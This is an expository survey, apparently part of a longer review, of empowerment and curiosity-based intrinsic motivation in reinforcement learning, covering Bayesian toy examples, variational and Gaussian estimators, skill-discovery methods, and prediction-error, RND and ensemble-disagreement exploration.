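A particular reading can still lower the value. Consider a robot that gives equal odds to a lamp switch being working or dead, where a dead switch makes bright and dark readings equally likely. The robot calculates 0.19 bits of control. If it sends "on" and reads "bright", the value rises to 0.35 bits. If it reads "dark", the switch must be dead, and the value falls to 0. A bright reading has probability 0.75, so the expected gain in control is about 0.07 bits, while the expected information gain about the switch is 0.31 bits.

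So the formula rewards higher estimates, while the proposal of Becker-Ehmck and colleagues concerns better ones. For an agent that mistook two fair coins for a working pair of buttons, a better estimate would be a lower one. They report that in simple grid worlds their agent still wanted to explore every state, but concentrated on areas where it perceived more influence and avoided randomness and traps. (Researchers have also tested empowerment as an account of how people explore.)

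Mantiuk and colleagues instead combine information gain and empowerment by adding or multiplying them, reasoning that information gain improves the model the agent uses to calculate empowerment. In the button box, if the agent uses its empowerment before the press, the sum favours A and B, but the product is 0 for every button. If it uses its empowerment after the reading, the product also favours A and B.

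*Active Inference* goes further and argues that empowerment need not be a separate objective, because an agent that minimises free energy explores, and exploring raises its subjective empowerment. For a Bayesian agent, convexity supports the claim that exploring raises subjective empowerment, on average and as long as the exploratory action does not leave the agent in a worse position. But the conclusion that empowerment need not be a separate objective seems too strong, because a purely information-seeking agent would have pressed D before A, and once it knows which world it is in, it has no reason to stay near a box it can control.

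### Thompson sampling in the box

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one world from its beliefs and acts as if it were real. This helped an empowerment-driven robot try an unfamiliar lamp, because the possible switches differed in how much control they offered, but it does not help with the box. The box's two possible worlds differ only in which button does what, so whichever one the agent draws, it thinks it already has 1 bit of control and will keep it after any press. The three buttons therefore tie at 1 bit instead of 0, and with random tie-breaking the agent presses C a third of the time.

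Thompson sampling does harm when combined with expected surprise. In either sampled world, A and B have certain results and C does not, so the agent presses C. The agent learns nothing about the world from the reading, and at the next step it samples again and presses C again. It never finds out what A does, whereas the same agent using its full beliefs would have had a chance of pressing A or B at the start.

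The rule works well when the agent has an external goal. For example, an agent whose goal is to get light presses A if it draws world 1 and B if it draws world 2, and either press reveals which world it is in.

### What a knowledge-seeking agent is sure to learn

An agent driven by information gain solves the button box in one press, because pressing A is enough for it to know what B would do. Orseau and colleagues prove a much more general result for their agent, whose hypotheses form a countable list of environments that may include random ones. The agent comes to predict correctly even the results of actions it never chooses.

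Bayesian prediction alone does not guarantee this. A Bayesian agent that always pressed C would forecast C perfectly and never learn about A or B. The knowledge-seeking agent does better because it always follows the policy with the largest expected information gain. With a finite list, the total information it can expect to gain over its life is at most the entropy of its prior, which is 1 bit in the box. The gain still available must therefore shrink towards zero. No other policy can then be expected to reveal much either, because its expected gain is no larger than that of the policy the agent follows.

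Surprise-seeking agents have a similar guarantee only when the environment has no noise. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments, which roughly means that their behaviour approaches the best possible for their own objective. This guarantee does not cover the box, because button C makes it non-deterministic.

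Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A trap ends the supply of new information, so a far-sighted agent counts it as a loss. This protects the agent only from traps that its hypotheses predict.

### When the true world is not on the list

The convergence result assumes that the agent's class of possible environments includes the true one. Leike, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the realizable case, where the data come from an unknown source in a known countable class. Orseau and colleagues make the assumption easier to satisfy by focusing on the class of all stochastic computable environments. A robot whose model has a fixed set of hidden states and a few parameters has a far smaller class, which almost certainly doesn't include the real world.

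Suppose that A and B both turn the lamp on, but the agent still considers only worlds 1 and 2. It presses A, sees light and becomes certain of world 1. It is now certain, wrongly, that B will turn the lamp off, so it expects no information from pressing B and stops learning. It also calculates its empowerment as 1 bit. The true value is about 0.32 bits, which comes from the difference between A, which always turns the lamp on, and C, whose outcome is a coin flip. If the agent does press B, it sees an outcome to which it gave zero probability, and it cannot use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

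Hypotheses that allow for error avoid that breakdown but can leave the agent almost certain of a false world. If an agent believes that A and B do the opposite of what they should one time in ten, in both worlds, when in fact both buttons behave like fair coins, each press multiplies the odds between the two worlds by 9 in a random direction. After 100 presses, the results favouring one world outnumber those favouring the other by about 8 on average, and a lead of 8 means odds of about 43 million to one. Later results will eventually bring the odds back to even, but they then drift away again.

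Information gain then rewards noise, which it was designed not to do. Each time the agent's belief returns to 0.5, the next press moves it to 0.9 and earns a reward of 0.53 bits, however often this has happened before. Modeling each button with its own unknown probability would put the true world back in the agent's hypothesis class, but pressing A would then teach the agent nothing about B.

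## Estimating empowerment from experience

Unlike the agent with the button box, most agents cannot list the possible versions of their world. They have to estimate a channel capacity from a record of what they did and what they then sensed. One way is to fit a model of the dynamics to the record and compute empowerment inside the model. Another is to train a network to infer the agent's actions from where it ended up, without modeling the dynamics. If the network's inferences are reliable, the actions must have affected where the agent ended up.

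### Blahut–Arimoto inside a learned model

The learning agents of Jung and colleagues have continuous states, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, but choose from a short list of actions, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can still go through the action sequences one by one. The difficulty is the score $d_i$ of each sequence, which was a sum over outcomes and now becomes an integral. They approximate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing random outcomes from the model and averaging:

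$$d_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{q(x_{ij}\mid x,a_i)}{\sum_k p_k\,q(x_{ij}\mid x,a_k)}$$

Here $x$ is the present state, $x_{i1},\dots,x_{iN}$ are the outcomes drawn for sequence $a_i$, and $p_k$ is the current probability of sequence $a_k$. With five actions, three steps and 200 draws per sequence, the algorithm needs about 3.1 million probability densities for each state. This number grows with the square of the number of sequences.

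The model $q$ comes from Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian way of fitting smooth curves to data. For any input it gives a mean prediction and a variance, which is small near past observations and large far from them. Jung and colleagues fit one Gaussian process for each combination of action and state variable, so a pendulum with two state variables and five possible torques needs ten. Each predicts how much its variable will change in one step. To look further ahead, the agent treats the mean prediction as the next state and predicts again. This ignores the uncertainty in the earlier predictions and so understates the uncertainty of the last one, though Jung and colleagues judged the error negligible over a few steps.

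The agent then repeats the following loop:

1. Predict the next state for each available action.
2. Compute the empowerment of each predicted state inside the model.
3. Move the scores of uncertain predictions towards the highest possible empowerment.
4. Take the action with the highest score and record what happens.
5. After every ten steps, refit the model to the whole record.

There is no separate exploration phase, because the optimistic bonus in step 3 largely decides where the agent goes until its predictions improve.

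Jung and colleagues first tested the drive with known dynamics. The agent swung up a pendulum and balanced it. It also kept a simulated bicycle from falling for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and some of its failures were from positions where no rider could have recovered. The hardest test was the acrobot, a two-part model of a gymnast that hangs from a bar and can apply force only at the hips. The acrobot swung up into a handstand and stayed there, but one of its three actions was a balancing controller that Jung and colleagues had designed for the handstand. This controller works only very close to that position.

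Only the pendulum experiment also tested learning. The pendulum was reset to hang straight down after each 500-step episode, but the agent kept its data. The agent first reached the top after about 250 steps, and its behaviour settled within three episodes. Jung and colleagues also gave the upright position as an explicit goal to RMAX, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that explores by treating unvisited parts of a grid as attractive. RMAX needed 23 episodes with the coarsest grid and 165 with the finest, though it eventually performed the task somewhat better.

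It is hard to know how much of this difference comes from the drive. A Gaussian process generalises from a few observations to nearby states, while RMAX had to try every action in nearly every grid cell. RMAX also had to find the reward. A fairer test would have given both agents the same transition model.

Jung and colleagues also had to choose how finely to distinguish states. Their simulated pendulum had no randomness, so they added Gaussian noise to its predicted states. Too much noise makes all action sequences indistinguishable, and too little makes all states equally empowered. They report that trial and error was the only way they knew to set the noise, the horizon and the step size together.

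### Gaussian channels learned from images

Enumerating action sequences is impractical for a robot with several continuously adjustable joints. The Gaussian-channel formula avoids this enumeration because it needs only a matrix that describes how the future state responds to small changes in the actions. Researchers usually derive that matrix from known equations. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) still does so, and uses a second matrix to select which variables count.

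Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, learned the matrix from images instead. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, developed the method further under the name Latent-GCE. Neural networks encode each observation $x$ as a short vector $f(x)$ and each sequence of $H$ actions as another vector $g(a)$. Another network outputs a matrix $G$ for each starting state, so that

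$$f(x_{t+H}) \approx G\bigl(f(x_t)\bigr)\,g(a_{t:t+H-1}) + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. The relation is linear in the encoded actions, but it can depend on the starting state in any way the network can learn. Training reduces two kinds of error, the error in reconstructing the observations and actions from their codes and the error in predicting the future code. The matrix then goes into the capacity formula, and the result becomes the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

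With the pendulum, the empowerment estimates settled after about 200,000 steps and the policy after about a million. A version that received only pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images also learned to swing the pendulum up. It needed two images because a single one does not show the pendulum's speed. In a harder test, the method kept a simulated one-legged hopper standing, whereas random actions made it fall.

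The weakness of both versions is that they do not measure the noise, on which a Gaussian channel's capacity depends. The 2019 version assumes noise of unit variance in the space of codes, and the 2020 version uses the same capacity formula. If the encoder spread its codes ten times as widely, the estimated capacity of each strongly responsive direction would rise by about 3.3 bits without any change in the world. The 2019 version regularises the codes, which limits this effect but does not tie their scale to the noise of a real sensor. Training also fits only the average outcome, so an action with erratic results can look as useful as a reliable action with the same average.

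The data come from the states the current policy visits. According to *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Latent-GCE needs good coverage of action sequences in regions of high empowerment, which gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) had already done without the linear relation. Its agent learns a model from recorded observations and control signals. The model must be differentiable so that the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted outcome. The agent then uses the model to improve a lower bound on its empowerment, without further trials in the environment. The bound is guaranteed only for the channel in the model, so it can exceed the agent's real empowerment if the model predicts control that does not exist.

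A learned model does not need to cover every detail of the dynamics. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that discovers which variables affect which others, and after what delay, and computes empowerment from that causal model. The method assumes that all relevant causes are observed.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

In 2003, David Barber and Felix Agakov published the lower bound that Karl and colleagues use. The bound also works without a model of the dynamics, and most recent estimators of empowerment rely on it.

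Suppose an agent in state $s_0$ makes a choice $Z$, which could be a sequence of actions or a skill, and then reaches an outcome $S_+$. The mutual information between choice and outcome is

$$I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(z \mid s_0,s_+)}{p(z \mid s_0)}\right]$$

The denominator is known, because the agent decides how it chooses. The numerator is the probability that the agent chose $z$, given where it ended up, and calculating it exactly would require the dynamics. So the agent trains a decoder $q(z \mid s_0,s_+)$, usually a neural network, to guess the choice from the outcome. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm gives

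$$I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(z \mid s_0,s_+)}{p(z \mid s_0)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s_+}\Bigl[D\bigl(p(Z \mid s_0,s_+)\,\|\,q(Z \mid s_0,s_+)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Relative entropy is never negative, so dropping the last term can only lower the result:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(z \mid s_0,s_+)}{p(z \mid s_0)}\right] \le I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0) \le \mathcal{E}(s_0)$$

The estimate can therefore fall short of the empowerment $\mathcal{E}(s_0)$ if the decoder is inaccurate or the agent does not choose actions in the way that gives it the most control.

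The corridor robot tosses a fair coin to switch the lamp on or off, and its sensor misreads one time in ten. The best decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to "on" after a bright reading and to "off" after a dark one, and the bound then equals the true value of 0.53 bits. A less confident decoder that uses 0.7 gives 0.36 bits. An overconfident one that uses 0.99 gives 0.32 bits, because its rare mistakes lower the bound sharply. A decoder that has learned nothing and always uses 0.5 gives 0 bits.

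The dynamics enter the bound only through the average over outcomes, which the agent can estimate by acting and observing what happens, without knowing the outcomes' probabilities. However, the bound is guaranteed only for outcomes the decoder was not trained on. A decoder that has memorised a short record will do well on that record even if the actions had no effect, and an agent that relies on this result will overestimate its control.

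### Variational information maximisation

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) turned the bound into a reward for agents that see images. They chose not to learn a model of the environment first because accurate models are hard to learn. Their method, often called VIM, alternates between updating a decoder and updating a *source*, the distribution over sequences of actions that the agent considers.

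The decoder trains on recorded experience. For each recorded start and end, it raises the probability of the actions that the agent actually took in between. The source then shifts towards sequences that the decoder can identify from their outcomes:

$$\omega(a \mid s_0) \propto \exp\Bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln q(a \mid s_0,s_+)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the source favours such sequences. If $\beta = 1$ and the decoder is perfect, this is exactly the Blahut–Arimoto update, in which each sequence's probability is multiplied by $2^{d_i}$. VIM thus replaces the table of outcome probabilities with a network trained on experience.

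The empowerment estimate also comes from the right-hand side. It is the logarithm of that side's sum over all action sequences, divided by $\beta$. Calculating the sum directly would mean enumerating the sequences again, so Mohamed and Rezende train another network to approximate its logarithm. One pass through the trained network then gives an estimate for any state.

They also have to limit how random the source can become, because otherwise the optimisation may diverge. Karl and colleagues argue that this results from working without a model, since optimising the source then reduces to making it as random as possible. Their own method uses a model to generate outcomes from the source's actions and evaluates the decoder on those outcomes, so the decoder's errors limit how random the source becomes.

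VIM matched exact calculations in small worlds but was not reliable elsewhere. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues compared it with Latent-GCE and the method of Karl and colleagues. All three methods moved a ball to the middle of a box, where it has the most room to move, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum.

### From action sequences to skills

VIM's action sequences are open-loop. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) replaces them with options, which are policies that can react to events. It proposes the mutual information between options and final states as a common measure of success for control without rewards, similar to data likelihood in other unsupervised learning.

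Later work usually calls the options skills. The decoder tries to guess a skill's code $z$ from the result, and the skill's reward is

$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s_0,s_+) - \log_2 p(z)$$

A skill earns a high reward by leading to outcomes that other skills do not produce. For example, if 16 equally likely skills lead to only four different places, with four skills for each, the best decoder can only narrow the skill down to four candidates. The reward is then $\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/16}$, or 2 bits, the same as for four skills that each lead to a different place.

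Learning alternates between fitting the decoder and improving the policy. If the decoder is perfect, the average reward equals the mutual information. With the decoder fixed, the agent improves its skills by ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward. Refitting the decoder can only raise it again. The mutual information therefore never falls from one round to the next, as long as the decoder fits perfectly each time and every policy update is an improvement. *Scaling Empowered Agents* proves this, credits earlier versions of the result to *Variational Intrinsic Control*, and acknowledges that neural networks do not meet these conditions in practice.

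The best-known skill learners vary this scheme. Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN) uses a decoder that predicts the skill from the states visited along the way instead of from the final state alone. Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS) uses the symmetry of mutual information to predict the next state from the skill. It rewards a skill for results that are easy to predict when the skill is known and hard to predict otherwise.

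Both algorithms were designed to find skills rather than to map empowerment across states, and they map it unreliably. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, both algorithms' estimates were correctly highest in the middle of the ball's box, but neither these estimates nor VIM's matched the known pattern for the pendulum.

### Measuring a repertoire without a simulator

A decoder needs no model of the dynamics, but it needs a lot of data. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, explain why this becomes a problem when an agent searches for its best set of skills. To score one set in one state, the agent has to carry out many of the set's skills from that state and observe where they lead. It has to repeat this for every set it considers and every state whose empowerment it estimates. Skillset Empowerment, the leading method at the time, might compare thousands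 of slightly different sets before each update. Because they need so much data, it and several other methods assume access to a simulator.

Levy and colleagues reduce the amount of real experience needed by predicting a short code $L$ for the outcome instead of the outcome itself. For a set of skills, they maximise

$$J = I(Z;L) - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[D\bigl(q(L \mid s_0,a)\,\|\,r(L \mid s_0,s_+)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

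Here $q$ predicts the code from the actions, and $r$ computes a code from the state that the agent reached. The first term is high when different skills use different actions. The second term penalizes differences that exist only in the actions. If two skills push a box to the same place by different routes, $q$ may give them different codes, but $r$ computes only one code from their shared final state, so it cannot match both.

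Most of the data for $J$ can come from the predicted codes, and the agent takes the rest mainly from stored experience. The code predictor is still a kind of learned model, but it is much easier to learn than a full simulator because it does not have to reproduce everything the agent will see. In one test environment, every pixel of the image shown to the agent changed colour after every action. No model could have predicted that image, but the agent could still predict its own future position.

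Levy and colleagues compared their method with Skillset Empowerment in five environments, giving the true dynamics only to Skillset Empowerment. When the agent had to move objects around in four rooms, the skills learned by their method carried 8.6 nats, equivalent to about 5,400 distinct skills, compared with 8.7 nats for Skillset Empowerment. Their method also achieved similar or better results in the other four environments. When Skillset Empowerment had to learn a simulator instead, it did well only in the one environment without randomness.

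The two objectives have the same best set of skills only under certain conditions, which are more realistic when the set is small. The skills are also open-loop, so Levy and colleagues warn that the method may measure control poorly over longer periods, especially in highly random environments. They measured how many skills an agent had from a single starting state, and did not train agents to look for better states.

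### Using skills to find empowered states

*Scaling Empowered Agents* adds that search. One policy practises skills, and their distinctness gives an estimate of the empowerment of their starting state. A second policy, called the seeking policy here, learns to reach states with high estimated empowerment.

Each training episode has two phases. The seeking policy acts for 100 steps, and the state it reaches becomes $s_0$. The agent then draws a random code and follows the matching skill for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot environments and 900 in the game Craftax-Classic. Four kinds of learning use the results:

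1. A classifier learns to pick out the true code from a batch of codes, given $s_0$ and a later state at a random delay.
2. The skill policy learns to raise the classifier's score, which makes the skills easier to tell apart.
3. The agent averages the scores it expects from eight random skills, and takes this as its empowerment estimate for a state.
4. The seeking policy learns with that estimate as its reward.

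The classifier has a restricted form. A network $\phi$ turns each state into a vector, every code $z$ is a direction in the same space, and the raw score is

$$f(s_0,s_+,z) = \frac{z \cdot \bigl(\phi(s_+) - \phi(s_0)\bigr)}{\tau}$$

with a constant $\tau = 0.1$. A skill scores well if it moves the state's vector in its own direction, so skills spread out as they learn. To turn the raw score into an estimate of information, the agent subtracts the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ over 1,024 codes. The result cannot exceed $\log_2 1024$, or 10 bits, even for an agent with far more than 1,024 distinguishable skills.

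This correction discourages exploration, so the agent omits it for the first 30% of training, phases it in over the next 50%, and uses it fully for the last 20%. The estimate is meant to be a lower bound on empowerment only in that last part.

### What the agents did

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing itself and its surroundings, and has 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, but this agent gets no reward for them. From about a billion steps onwards, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. With the same amount of training, the best earlier intrinsic exploration method unlocked about 5.5.

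The other environments simulate robots. Ant has a four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball, and AntSoccer uses the same arena but a different definition of what the robot should control. In BuilderBench, a gripper can move three cubes.

| Environment | Variables that count | What the seeking policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 state variables | Walks to the middle of the arena and stays there | Run outwards in different directions |
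| AntSoccer | The ball's position | Goes to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The three cubes' positions | Moves the gripper behind the cubes and stays there | Knock the cubes in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | The 12 items in the inventory | Gathers materials, builds a crafting table and makes tools | Mine, build and make further tools |

VIM and Latent-GCE were the baselines in the robot environments. Neither agent moved much in Ant. In AntSoccer, neither reached the ball consistently, and when the Latent-GCE agent did, it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where there are fewer ways to move it. In BuilderBench, both agents disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them. The comparison depends on new implementations because VIM has no public code and Latent-GCE's is incomplete. These implementations reproduced the earlier pendulum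 results, in which Latent-GCE found the upright position and VIM did not.

In Craftax-Classic, some agents built shelters from plants and crafting tables early in training when enemies were nearby. They also learned to avoid or kill zombies and skeletons, as expected, since death means zero empowerment. Survival alone does not explain the rest of their behaviour, because an agent rewarded only for staying alive did not learn the more complex crafting. The examples of shelters and fighting come from selected episodes, so they do not show how often the behaviour occurs.

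Changing either of two parts of the method worsened the results. In one variant, the agent practised skills only from the episode's starting state, rather than from wherever the seeking policy had taken it. It still learned skills, but its seeking policy did not reliably reach the middle of the arena or the cubes. Another variant replaced the restricted classifier with a more flexible one. In AntSoccer, the ball then visited 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 for the full method, and the final skills barely moved the ball.

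### How weak are the assumptions?

The agent in *Scaling Empowered Agents* never uses the transition probabilities and has no hand-written reward, but its designers still decide which variables count towards empowerment. The same robot in the same arena walks to the middle if all its variables count, and to the ball if only the ball's position does. In Craftax-Classic, the designers left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent seeking control over them might learn skills that lower its own health. They included the inventory instead. Many of the game's achievements consist of collecting, making or placing items, so the agent's objective favoured a good number of them even though it was not told about them.

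This choice is hard to avoid, because a high estimate can come from trivial movements. One variant used a classifier trained only on skills that began at the recorded starting state. In Ant, where all 42 variables count, this classifier learned to recognise tiny disturbances, so the estimate was high although the robot hardly went anywhere. The flexible classifier also gave higher estimates and worse behaviour than the full method in Ant, although estimates from different classifiers are not strictly comparable. The designers reduce the problem in the robot environments by adding noise to the states that the classifier sees. The amount of noise sets the resolution, which Jung and colleagues had to choose by trial and error.

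The game results also required copying the state of the game, which can't be done with a physical robot. To train the classifier for Craftax-Classic, the program copied the state at the end of the seeking phase and ran additional skills from the copy. This added 0.9 simulator steps for every ordinary step. The reported totals leave these out, so a reported billion steps is actually about 1.9 billion. A version that did not copy states also scored well on achievements, but its empowerment estimates collapsed.

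The agents' reward was not yet a strict lower bound on empowerment when their achievements were counted at a billion steps. Training lasted two billion steps, and at the halfway point the correction that makes the estimate a lower bound had only 40% of its full weight. Agents trained without the correction did best, with more than nine achievements, while agents that used it fully from the start unlocked far fewer. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the skill-based reward produces interesting behaviour than that it measures empowerment.

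Even a valid lower bound can be far too low, because it counts only the control that the agent's present skills exercise. If the corridor robot has no skill that presses the lamp switch, its estimate for the lamp is 0 bits, and it neglects the switch as it would if it had modelled the switch as dead. Jung and colleagues' agent could use its bonus to get out of such a trap. The seeking policy has no equivalent, so it depends on random actions and the early, uncorrected reward for new experience.

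In Ant and AntSoccer, the full method soon visited nearly every part of the arena, so this was hardly a problem. Craftax-Classic is much larger, and the agent left 14 or 15 of the 22 achievements undone. It scored better without the correction, which suggests that too little exploration was part of the reason.

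## Curiosity computed from learned predictors

An agent that estimates its empowerment from the skills it already has needs some other reason to go where those skills don't reach. Prediction-based drives can supply one, provided that the agent has a predictor. In most current work this is a neural network that trains only on what the agent itself has observed, in a loop:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the agent records the resulting observation.
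2. The predictor forecasts that observation, or some features of it, from the previous observation and the action.
3. The size of the error becomes the reward for the action.
4. The predictor trains on the new record, which lowers its error on similar transitions.
5. The policy trains to collect more reward, which takes the agent towards transitions that the predictor still gets wrong.

An agent that computes curiosity from a learned predictor doesn't need the true dynamics, a prior or a list of possible worlds. But it can't separate ignorance from noise as a Bayesian agent can, because it only has the size of its prediction error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) lists four causes of this error, of which only the first is a good reason to explore: the predictor may have been trained on too few similar cases, the thing it predicts may be random, it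 may lack the necessary information or capacity, or its training may have failed to find the best available solution.

### Predicting only what concerns the agent

Suppose the predictor has to forecast every pixel of the next camera image, and the image shows leaves moving in the wind. The error on the leaves stays high, so the agent goes on watching them although they make no difference to it. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use this example to argue that a curious agent should predict only what it can control or what can affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three parts:

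- An encoder turns each image $s$ into a short list of features, $\phi(s)$.
- An inverse model guesses the action $a_t$ from the features before and after it, $\phi(s_{t-1})$ and $\phi(s_t)$.
- A forward model forecasts $\phi(s_t)$ from $\phi(s_{t-1})$ and $a_t$.

The reward is the forward model's error, multiplied by a constant $\eta$ that sets its scale:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_t) - \phi(s_t) \bigr\rVert^2$$

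The encoder is trained together with the inverse model, so it learns to keep information that helps identify the action, and nothing in this training encourages it to keep information about the leaves. The inverse model predicts actions, as the decoder does in empowerment estimation, but here the agent gets no reward when the prediction is correct.

The encoder reliably keeps what the agent controls, but it may leave out other things that can affect the agent. For example, an approaching car can hurt the agent, but if the car moves the same way whatever the agent does, it doesn't help to identify the agent's action.

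Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*, where the only external reward was for finding a vest. An agent without curiosity failed to reach the vest from 270 steps away, while ICM agents and agents that predicted pixels both learned to. The pixel-predicting agents never succeeded from 350 steps away, while ICM agents succeeded in two runs out of three. When white noise covered 40% of the image, ICM agents still achieved a perfect score from the nearer starting point, but the pixel-predicting agents struggled.

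With no external reward, an ICM agent crossed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It never got past a pit at 38% of the level. Jumping the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that always dies there gets no sign that there is anything beyond it.

Further training on curiosity could also undo what an agent had learned from it. The policy from level 1 travelled an average distance of 319 in level 3 without further training, but only 97 after more training there with curiosity as the only reward. The agent had met an obstacle it could not pass, and its predictor had already learned everything on the near side, so almost no reward was left and the policy degenerated.

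### Fifty-four environments without a reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the end-of-episode signal, which can reveal information about the task because in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. Without the signal, the agent avoids death only because dying returns it to the start of the game, which it can already predict.

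The study compared four kinds of features for the predictor to forecast. Ideally, features would be compact, stable (so that the target does not change while the predictor learns), and sufficient (so that they leave out nothing important). None of the four clearly has all three properties.

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output of a fixed random network | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
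| Variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse-model features, as in ICM | No | Yes | Perhaps |

Agents that used raw pixels as features did badly in every environment. In 75% of the Atari games, agents with inverse-model features collected more game points than an agent acting at random, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The small gap is surprising because random features come from an untrained network. Learned features did seem to transfer better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* One agent with random features, trained on 2,048 copies of that game at once, discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

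These scores may overstate how useful curiosity is in general. Game designers lead players from one new thing to the next and award points along the way, so an agent that looks for novelty will often collect points by accident. In *Breakout*, every brick the ball destroys earns points and also leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. In a few games, though, the curious agents did worse than random ones. Nobody designs an ordinary building to put interesting things where a robot should go, so novelty may be a poorer guide there.

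### The noisy television, switched on

An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps earning reward for as long as it watches noise. The 54-environment study had not encountered this noisy-television problem in its games, so it tested for the problem in a nine-room maze with one distant goal. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The study then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random features and inverse-model features, although some agents reached the goal consistently after a long time.

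ICM's features had ignored the white noise in *Doom*, which was unrelated to the agent's actions. The television picture, however, changes when the agent presses the button. The picture therefore helps the inverse model identify the action, so training favors features that represent it.

The problem can also occur without a television. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for its prediction errors kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so at the boundary the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it into the other room. Because the two rooms look very different, the error was large every time.

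### A predictor with no dynamics to learn

Random Network Distillation (RND), the method that Burda and colleagues propose, replaces the forecast with a made-up problem. One network, the target $f$, has random weights that never change. A second network, $\hat{f}$, trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent has seen, and the reward for a new observation is its error:

$$r_t = \bigl\lVert \hat{f}(s_t) - f(s_t) \bigr\rVert^2$$

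The target's output has no meaning, but it is useful because the predictor $\hat{f}$ copies it well on familiar observations and badly on unfamiliar ones. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so randomness doesn't cause error, and the predictor can have enough capacity to match the target exactly. The remaining causes of error are too little data and imperfect training.

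In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND agents with no external reward consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. Agents that also received the game's points averaged 8,152, compared with 2,497 for agents without a curiosity reward and 4,753 for an average human. When Burda and colleagues kept the rest of the method but trained the predictor to forecast the next observation, the score fell to 400.

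RND agents were worse at long-term planning. To finish the level, a player has to save two of the level's four keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut, which the agents rarely did. Once they had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept jumping over a moving skull or passing between laser gates, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in their past experience.

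Random network distillation (RND) avoids the problem of unknown dynamics by not modelling them. It measures whether an observation is familiar, not whether the agent knows what its actions do. Once an agent in the button box has seen the lamp on and off, both readings are familiar, so RND gives it no reason to try a new button. A reward based on the error in forecasting the reading after each press would give it one.

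### Disagreement among several predictors

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, keep the forecast but change what counts as a reward. They train five forward models that start from different random weights and learn from different random samples of the agent's record. The reward is the variance of their forecasts:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\lVert f_k(s_{t-1},a_t) - \bar{f}(s_{t-1},a_t)\bigr\rVert^2$$

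where $\bar{f}$ is the average forecast and $K=5$.

The models differ when they have little data to constrain them, but as data accumulate they come to agree, even about a random outcome, because they all converge on its average. Suppose each model forecasts a fair coin, with tails as 0 and heads as 1, from its own sample of $n$ tosses. The squared error stays at about 0.25 for any large $n$, but the variance between the models' forecasts is about $0.25/n$, or 0.0025 after 100 tosses. This variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as the expected information gain does.

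Pathak and colleagues checked this with pictures of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward from prediction error stayed higher for 1s than for 0s, while the reward from disagreement fell to almost zero for both. In the maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when the television was absent and better when it was present.

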